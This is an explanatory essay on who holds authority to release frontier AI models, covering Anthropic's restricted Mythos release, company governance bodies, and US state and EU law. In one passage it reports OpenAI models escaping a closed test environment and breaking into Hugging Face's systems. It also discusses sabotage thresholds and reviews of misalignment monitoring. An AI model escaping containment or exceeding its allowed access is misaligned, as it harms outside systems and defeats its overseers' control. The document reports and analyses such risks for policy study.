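# Who decides whether powerful AI models are released? Private authority and democratic legitimacy

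## What is decided when a frontier model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Only a few companies build such models, and each decides who outside the company may use its models, when, and on what terms. Release authority is the power to make these decisions in practice, with or without a right to do so. Whether private firms should hold that power is a question of political philosophy as well as technology policy. The question drew wide attention in April 2026, when a company judged a model it had built too dangerous to sell to the public.

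On 7 April, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity work.

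Anthropic based its decision on the model's skill at breaking software. Within a few weeks, its staff had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being very hard to attack. The same skill can help people repair flaws or exploit them. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with this skill before long, and wanted defenders to start patching first.

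No written rule required Anthropic to make this decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It also called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained. The cyber capabilities that drove the decision were not on the policy's list of threats, and the card covers them in a separate chapter.

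The law did not require this restraint either. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay from the same month, argues that no regulator could have demanded it and no government could have prevented a wide release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not specify by how much, and enforcement of those provisions was not due to begin until August 2026. The Californian and New York laws on frontier models require disclosure but do not let regulators halt deployment. The essay's claim about governments turned out slightly too strong, because in June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to suspend access to two later Anthropic models. But that order came after the models' release, and nothing in April required a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model or withholding one.

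### The separate choices

Releasing a frontier model involves several decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment decisions as settling whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. A company makes these choices at different times and can reverse some of them.

The earliest decision comes before any outsider can use the model. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. It first held a 24-hour internal review, something it had never done before, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Internal use is not strictly release, but it can affect the public. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography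 that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, reported the weaknesses to the US government and kept their methods secret. Even if a company switches off an internal model, its staff still know what the model found. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, and that outsiders have little oversight of this.

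The company then chooses who gets access first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) makes a game-theoretic case for giving defenders early access. In its model, a public release gives the newest system to both defender and attacker, while a pre-release gives it only to the defender and leaves the attacker one generation behind. Welfare in the model depends on the gap in capability between the two sides rather than on how capable the newest system is. This supports Glasswing's general approach, but it doesn't help much with the harder practical question of who counts as a defender, because the model includes only one of the many defenders that exist in practice.

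According to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, Anthropic proposed giving some 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of around 120 organisations, and the White House objected on security grounds. Officials reportedly also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity. Anthropic replied, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that computing capacity was not a constraint and that it was still talking with the government about admitting others. A month later it admitted about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, over twice the number in the reported proposal. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the criterion for choosing them, which was that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic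 estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion is sensible, but Anthropic both wrote and applied it. A small country's cybersecurity agency might have proposed a different one, since an attack affecting the country's entire population would still affect fewer than 100 million people.

A company can revoke access it has granted, but those who had early access keep their head start. The company can also lose control over who has access. Just Security noted that within weeks of the announcement, reports emerged that unauthorised users had got hold of Mythos.

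Safeguards and prices determine how much of a model each user gets. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two configurations. It describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 as the version for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 routes risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the ability to complete them. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, said the company had set the filters conservatively, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

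On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to put Mythos-level capabilities on general sale. Seven days later it put them on general sale with safeguards. It had run internal and external tests before the release, and its change of assessment may have been well founded, but no law required it to persuade anyone outside the company.

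The split has since become routine. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists two models built on the same underlying system, a Mythos model for vetted organisations and a Fable model for everyone else. The Mythos model's price is roughly a third of what Mythos Preview cost once partners had used up their credits. A company can change such prices and filters at any time.

A release decision also covers the written conditions of use. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy listed 69 prohibited uses, while that of Reka, a smaller developer, listed 15. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited disinformation or misinformation, but only seven explicitly mentioned weapons. Klyman found that developers alone decided what counted as acceptable and rarely explained how they enforced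 the rules.

Publishing a model's weights is a different kind of choice. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can copy the model and run it without the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the researcher Irene Solaiman's scale of release options, which runs from fully closed through staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface and downloadable weights to fully open. Each step trades some control for openness. While users reach the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor them, enforce its rules and cut them off. It permanently loses these abilities when the weights can be downloaded, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the point of irreversibility there.

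That step matters more now that open models are closer to the frontier. The same paper cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. In OpenAI's own tests before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, one company's decision to withhold a model delays access to its capabilities by only some months, and another company can then end that delay permanently by publishing the weights of a comparable model.

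The last decision is whether to withdraw a model. A developer can take a hosted model offline and later restore it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, withdrawing it on the government's instruction and bringing it back with the government's approval. Withdrawal stops further use, but it does not recall stolen data or undo the patches that defenders wrote while they had the model. Open weights cannot be withdrawn, so any outside body that wanted a say over them would have to get it before publication. With a hosted model, it could still act after release, but it could not reverse what had already happened.

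Outsiders often cannot tell which of these choices a company has made. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only seven developers disclosed the stages of a model's release, and only seven disclosed the level of risk at which they would refuse to release one.

### Power, authority, legitimacy and democratic input

Power is the ability to bring about results for other people, whether or not they agree. Anthropic had power over every software maintainer who wanted Mythos Preview, because it could grant or refuse them access.

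A person has authority when a set of rules gives them the right to decide something. Anthropic's internal rules give its Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment. This authority applies inside the company and does not extend to a hospital abroad, even if the model could break into the hospital's systems.

Legitimacy has a normative and a sociological sense. Normative legitimacy is the right to exercise power over others, and philosophers disagree about what confers it. Someone has sociological legitimacy when the people subject to their power believe they exercise it rightfully. A mayor who secretly rigged an election that the whole town believes was fair has sociological legitimacy but not normative legitimacy.

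Democratic input is any way for the people affected by a decision, or their representatives, to influence it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped write principles for a model. The paper proposes a scale of "democracy levels" because input comes in degrees. A company that invites comments receives input without giving up any power, whereas one that must obey a vote gives some up.

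Whether a model is safe is a separate question from who has the right to release it. Suppose that Fable 5's safeguards work perfectly and nobody ever comes to harm through it. Anthropic will have judged the risk correctly, but it will still have taken that risk on behalf of hundreds of millions of people who never agreed to let it, and the good result does not change that. Now suppose that a parliament debates a model for a year and approves it by a fair vote, and criminals then use it to shut down hospitals. The parliament had the right to decide but decided badly. Test results can show that a model is safe, but showing that whoever approved its release had the right to do so takes different evidence, such as the record of a fair vote.

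One reply is that a company's knowledge gives it the better claim to decide. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) calls this arrangement "frontier-provider sovereignty" and acknowledges its advantages. The company closest to a new capability can respond before the danger spreads, and may stop releases whose risks users could not detect in time. But the paper objects that a developer may judge a model's dangers well in the abstract and still be badly placed to judge what is acceptable in a particular organisation. The objection also applies outside organisations. Anthropic's engineers can estimate how often Fable 5's filters will turn away an honest biologist and how often they will stop a dishonest one. But they have no special expertise in deciding how many honest biologists it is acceptable to turn away in order to stop one dishonest one, because that is a judgement about other people's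 interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not claim final authority for companies either. The same paper reports a June 2026 essay in which he called for technical testing and auditing of frontier models, with releases blocked or reversed if they fall short of safety standards.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies often describe the wide release of a model as democratisation. *Democratising AI* (Elizabeth Seger and co-authors, 2023) found that people use the word for four different goals, which sometimes conflict.

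Democratising *use* means making AI tools available to more people, as Anthropic did when it put Fable 5 on general sale. Democratising *development* means letting more people take part in building and adapting models, which open weights make much easier. Democratising *profits* means spreading the money AI earns beyond the firms that own it; a tax on AI companies that paid for public services would do this even if the public never used a model. Democratising *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about AI, including whether to release a model. Seger and co-authors give governance precedence because the other three goals conflict with one another and with safety, and somebody has to settle the trade-offs through a process that people can accept as fair.

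Their test case is Stability AI, the company that openly released the image generator Stable Diffusion. The release immediately let more people use and develop the model. As *4 ways to think about democratizing AI [GovAI Linkpost]* recounts the argument, Stable Diffusion can make art but also damaging fake pictures of real people, and Stability AI decided that everyone should have it. The people who might appear in those pictures had no vote. Seger therefore doubts that the release was a step towards democratic governance.

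*What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, makes the same point with an older technology. In the 1950s, American parents could buy their children a toy laboratory that contained real uranium. Access to uranium was more "democratic" then than it is now, but few people want to return to that. They argue that a society is democratic when it decides matters of public concern through a fair and equal procedure, which may well lead to a decision to restrict access.

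Releasing a model to everyone gives each person a choice about their own use of it, but no say in how others use it. Most of the danger from a powerful cyber model comes from other people's use, and having an account does little to help a patient whose hospital is hacked. A company that hosts the model also keeps control of its price and filters and can shut it off. If the company publishes the weights instead, it gives up that control, and the public can't later vote to withdraw the model because the copies can't be recalled.

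A serious argument against restricted access is that it concentrates advantages in the organisations a company picks and may leave citizens who lack a powerful tool at the mercy of those who have it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument against Anthropic in April 2026. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him as saying that some people have long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people". Altman runs a competitor, which is a reason to be cautious about his motive but does not refute the argument. Unequal access can damage political equality, which gives the public a good reason to choose wide release if it ever has the choice. Even so, when a company chooses wide release, the public has not made that decision.

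OpenAI's *Our principles* uses "democratization" to cover both access to AI for everyone and a commitment that democratic processes, not AI labs alone, should settle key decisions. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that OpenAI emphasises access, which allows it to remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. OpenAI can widen access by selling its products widely, but to meet its commitment on democratic decisions, it would have to accept that somebody else could overrule it about a release.

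## Who inside a company can approve or stop a release?

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview fell outside its own risk policy, but for most other dangers, companies use such policies to set out how they will judge a model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policies cover how companies assess risk in detail, but often include much less about who makes the final decision. Finding out who could refuse a release also requires looking at who appoints a company's directors.

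### From test results to a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It is the fourth update to version 3.0, a complete rewrite that Anthropic adopted in February. The procedure described here comes from version 3.0 and the changes Anthropic announced in the following months.

Anthropic's staff first test whether a model has crossed a threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, for automating AI research, or for "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with wide access to sensitive systems manipulates the training or deployment of its successors. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping at least its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft. For sabotage, it commits to describing what its models can do and how it monitors them. For automated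 research, it commits to pursuing the goals on its safety roadmap, which it does not treat as binding.

Staff then set out the dangers in a Risk Report, which covers every public model and any internal model that Anthropic thinks adds significant risk. The report also explains why the company is going ahead. Anthropic publishes these reports only every three to six months, so a model does not need its own report before launch. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, updates the assessment for any new model.

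It is less clear who then approves the release. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found no obvious answer in the company's share prospectus. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Williams and Freund list board sign-off for models above a certain capability among the improvements Anthropic could easily have made, which implies that version 3.0 did not require it.

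The rewrite does require the board's approval in one situation. Suppose tests show that a model would make a biological attack noticeably more likely, but a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model. Anthropic could argue that its own release would add little danger. If it relies even partly on this argument, known as a marginal risk assessment, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body described below, must approve the Risk Report. This check is sensible because any company in a race can tell itself that somebody else would have released a similar model anyway. But the rule does not apply when Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is low, as it did with Mythos Preview, and a company that wants to launch has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

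Until February, Anthropic also implied that it would pause development and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable. It dropped this commitment, arguing that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less responsible rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment already had an escape clause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow in practice. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

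Anthropic's employees can object by reporting suspected breaches anonymously, and those with regular clearance can read the unredacted Risk Reports. A third party checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, though a company can follow every procedure and still misjudge a model.

### The trust above Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It owns one share of a special class, Class T, that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It began with much less power. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and a majority only later.

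Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed its newest member, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke.

The trust has only indirect influence over a release. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and must work through the directors it elects. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the trust can block important decisions, but Anthropic has not disclosed the terms. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the company's certificate of incorporation entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Selling access to a model that stays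 on Anthropic's servers would not obviously count as a transfer.

A vacancy weakened the trust further. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, so the trust lacked the majority it had a right to. When the board ties, the chief executive has the deciding vote unless he has a conflict of interest.

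Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November. The trust kept its right to elect most of the board, while the founders gained control over most other shareholder votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, drawing on the revised prospectus, reports that an entity run by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and ordinary shareholders hold the rest. The founders can therefore elect the three directors the trust does not choose. Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one of those three.

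It is less clear whether shareholders can still abolish the trust. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. loops found no such power in the certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in October. If the power survives and the founders' new votes count towards the supermajority, outside investors could not abolish the trust without the founders' help. That would protect the trust from investors but make its survival depend on people it is supposed to oversee.

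Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to hold seats that the trust fills. Reuters also reports that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the trust elects most of the board, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

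Anthropic's legal form makes it easier for the company to withhold a model. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated public purpose. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that purpose. Directors who withheld a profitable model would have a legal defence, but the company's legal form doesn't give people harmed by a release a right to stop it.

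### The committee that can overrule OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI is clearer about who decides. Under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and last revised in April 2025, staff test models for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

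The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, can overrule that decision. Its authority rests on agreements that OpenAI made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions in return for letting OpenAI turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The Foundation owns only 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all its directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' returns. The committee can demand changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Anthropic has not publicly described any comparable power for its trust.

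The committee has used its authority, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he said that it had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay, and that its requests for more information had held up a model on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony in a September report and calls it encouraging.

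This is the best evidence at either company that an overseer has slowed a release, but the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Getting two more weeks of tests would not show that the committee could stop a launch the chief executive was determined to go through with.

OpenAI's board had the formal power to remove its chief executive but could not make the removal last. It fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. After a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety, so this was not a dispute over a release. Still, Anthropic's trust would probably face similar pressure if it tried to replace directors in a crisis.

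Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is independent or well enough equipped. At the time of its report, it counted Kolter as the only Foundation director who was not also on the board of the business. Two recent appointees to both boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The committee's members work part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the agreements offer stronger protection than earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker that directors on both boards would find it hard not to be "dazzled" by potential profits.

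The campaign opposed the restructuring from the start, and its criticism of board overlap is now partly out of date. Stokel-Walker reports that in September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who attends meetings of the commercial board only as a non-voting observer. That appears to meet the agreements' requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. The question about staff is still open. More fundamentally, OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the committee is entitled to veto.

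### A failure before any release

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident is the most serious known test of OpenAI's oversight.

Not For Private Gain's account suggests that OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber tests. The committee's responsibilities cover development as well as release, but the public does not know whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI says the committee will oversee its investigation. If the committee heard about the problem only after the attack, its power to halt a launch could not have prevented it.

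OpenAI then stopped some of its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the company's new safeguards to the incident and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, as defined in the Preparedness Framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused work on Astra and kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

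OpenAI had never specified the safeguards for a Critical model, though it had planned to add them to the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was now improvising them. Kolter and the rest of the committee could still object to Astra's release, but they had no standard agreed in advance to hold the company to.

Some promises carry legal penalties. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law, and the company faces penalties in California if it breaks the framework. But Not For Private Gain found that the framework omits the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a Critical level, and that it mostly covers models released outside the company. OpenAI's stricter promises are therefore in its voluntary document. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic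 also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published risk frameworks, but none of them has a trust or a nonprofit above its board. As at an ordinary company, managers run the business, the board can overrule them, and shareholders elect the board. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and xAI is part of SpaceX. Founders hold most of the shareholder votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX.

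| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who can veto it | Who appoints those with the veto | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not clearly stated | The board; the trust's own veto powers are undisclosed | The trust elects four directors and the founders control the vote for three; trustees elect their successors | Scaling policy, system cards, redacted Risk Reports |
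| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated alternative | The Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Preparedness Framework, legal compliance framework, system cards |
| Google DeepMind | Management | Alphabet's board | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most votes | Risk framework, model cards |
| Meta | Management | Meta's board | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | Risk framework |
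| xAI | Management | SpaceX's board | Shareholders; Elon Musk holds most votes | Risk framework |

### How far outsiders can check the reasoning

Publishing a risk assessment lets other people check it for mistakes. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The section covers misalignment, when a model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong capabilities that they could hide, and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It also argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, the company's safeguards would have some chance of preventing it.

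METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* reaches the same overall conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes the review as challenging the method but affirming the result. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

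This disagreement about reasons will matter more as models become more capable, because the fact that reassured METR will stop being true and Anthropic will have to rely on the parts of the argument that METR found weak.

In the review, some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the published version could not have discovered this. Version 3.0 of the scaling policy required an external review only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund call the first condition a very high bar. Since April the trust has been able to request a review in other cases and to approve the company's choice of reviewer, but these powers don't give outsiders the right to demand a review.

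METR's review also came too late to affect the release. Mythos 5 reached its first customers in June. Anthropic published its Risk Report on the model two months later, and METR's criticism followed two months after that. The criticism may improve the next assessment, but METR had no power to delay a launch.

Insiders choose the overseers at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees elect one another, and the OpenAI Foundation's board fills its own seats. Many universities and charities work this way, and it can protect an organisation's purpose from investors who care more about profit. But a hospital whose systems become easier to attack after a release has no vote on who the overseers are, and it cannot require them to explain why they allowed the release. The public learned of the OpenAI committee's two delays only because one of the company's founders sued another. The attorneys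 general come closest to being outside overseers, since they can hold OpenAI to the promises it made them. Those promises include a yearly public report on its mission, but OpenAI will write that report, and Not For Private Gain is still asking it to include the committee's decisions.

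## Why does the decision fall to private developers?

In most countries, a company may sell a new product unless a law forbids it. For some goods, such as new medicines, the law requires a company to get a regulator's approval first. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a law for frontier models, so a developer can decide on its own to release one.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest training runs to the US government, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Just Security notes that bills on frontier models have repeatedly stalled in Congress. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was based on export controls. The US laws written specifically for frontier models come from three states.

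### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

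The law does not set a level of risk above which a company must hold a model back. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a company found such a risk in testing, it could publish the finding and release the model on the same day, as long as its own framework allowed this.

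The duty to follow the framework is the closest thing in the law to a limit on release. If a company promises not to release models above a certain level of danger and then releases one, California's attorney general can sue. But the company writes the promise and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company with this duty.

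Giving a model to selected customers counts as deployment, so a restricted release brings the same duties as a general one. Purely internal use does not count as deployment. If a large developer assesses the catastrophic risk from internal use, it must send a summary to the state, but the public has no right to see that summary.

New York nearly went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state's attorney general could have sought an injunction, which might have stopped a release.

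Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the prohibition and the injunctions and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The resulting law is close to California's and takes effect in January 2027.

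The final act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The statement only has to cover such things as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The act gives officials no power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

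In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This check is stricter than those in the other two states, but the audits do not begin until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

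The EU can go further than any of these states. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 93* page states that the Commission may request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats such a request as a requirement, reserved for the most extreme cases. Before making a request, officials may open a formal dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers legally binding.

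In its published answers for developers, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice and says this will not change in August. If those talks fail, it can demand access to a model, require the developer to reduce risks, or impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also lists restriction and recall as steps for serious cases.

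European officials can order a model withdrawn or recalled, and a company that earns billions in Europe has good reason to take that power seriously. But developers do not need approval before release, so they still make the first decision. Officials must then notice a problem, establish that it is serious and intervene. Their order applies to the European market, so a model withdrawn in Paris could remain on sale in New York. A recall also would not retrieve copies of published weights.

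### A choice by governments

Lawmakers have considered tougher rules. California's SB 1047 would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut a model down, and would have let the attorney general sue for damages if a model caused a catastrophe. Critics told lawmakers that computing power was a poor measure of danger and that the shutdown requirement would discourage open development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations shaped SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

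Elected politicians in both California and New York could have enacted a stronger law but chose a weaker one. This gives the present arrangement some democratic support, since voters can hold those politicians responsible for it. But that support is limited, because the politicians decided how heavily to regulate developers in general and did not approve the release of any particular model. People outside the two states also could not vote for them.

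China shows that a state can require permission before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, regulators decide which chatbots may launch. The public has no say in these decisions, because citizens cannot vote the regulators out and risk punishment if they criticise the government too openly.

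### Knowledge, speed and computing power

Even a government that wanted to decide would depend on the developer for information. The developer designs the tests, monitors the model during training and has often used it for weeks before anyone outside the company hears of it. A regulator that sees only a published summary cannot easily tell whether the developer tested the right things.

The law can narrow this gap, for example by giving the Commission the right to demand access to models. Developers can also know more than outsiders and still not know enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) points out that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. OpenAI's staff saw but misjudged warning signs before the company's models attacked Hugging Face.

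The slowness of government is a bigger obstacle. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the dates support it. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, whereas Anthropic took seven days to change its mind about putting Mythos-level capabilities on general sale.

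Ball would rather regulate AI companies than particular models, because rules written for particular models become outdated. Laws often apply above a fixed amount of computing power, but as hardware and methods improve, smaller firms exceed that threshold with models that are no longer at the frontier. A new technique can also produce a frontier model below the threshold. For example, developers improved "reasoning" models through extra training after the main run, and many existing thresholds would not have covered them. Developers also update their models almost weekly, so it may be unclear which version a regulator has approved.

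California has tried to deal with this problem by requiring a state department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, though the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The problem is worse for detailed technical rules than for a general power to intervene. The Commission, for example, had the power to withdraw a dangerous model without having to predict which model that would be.

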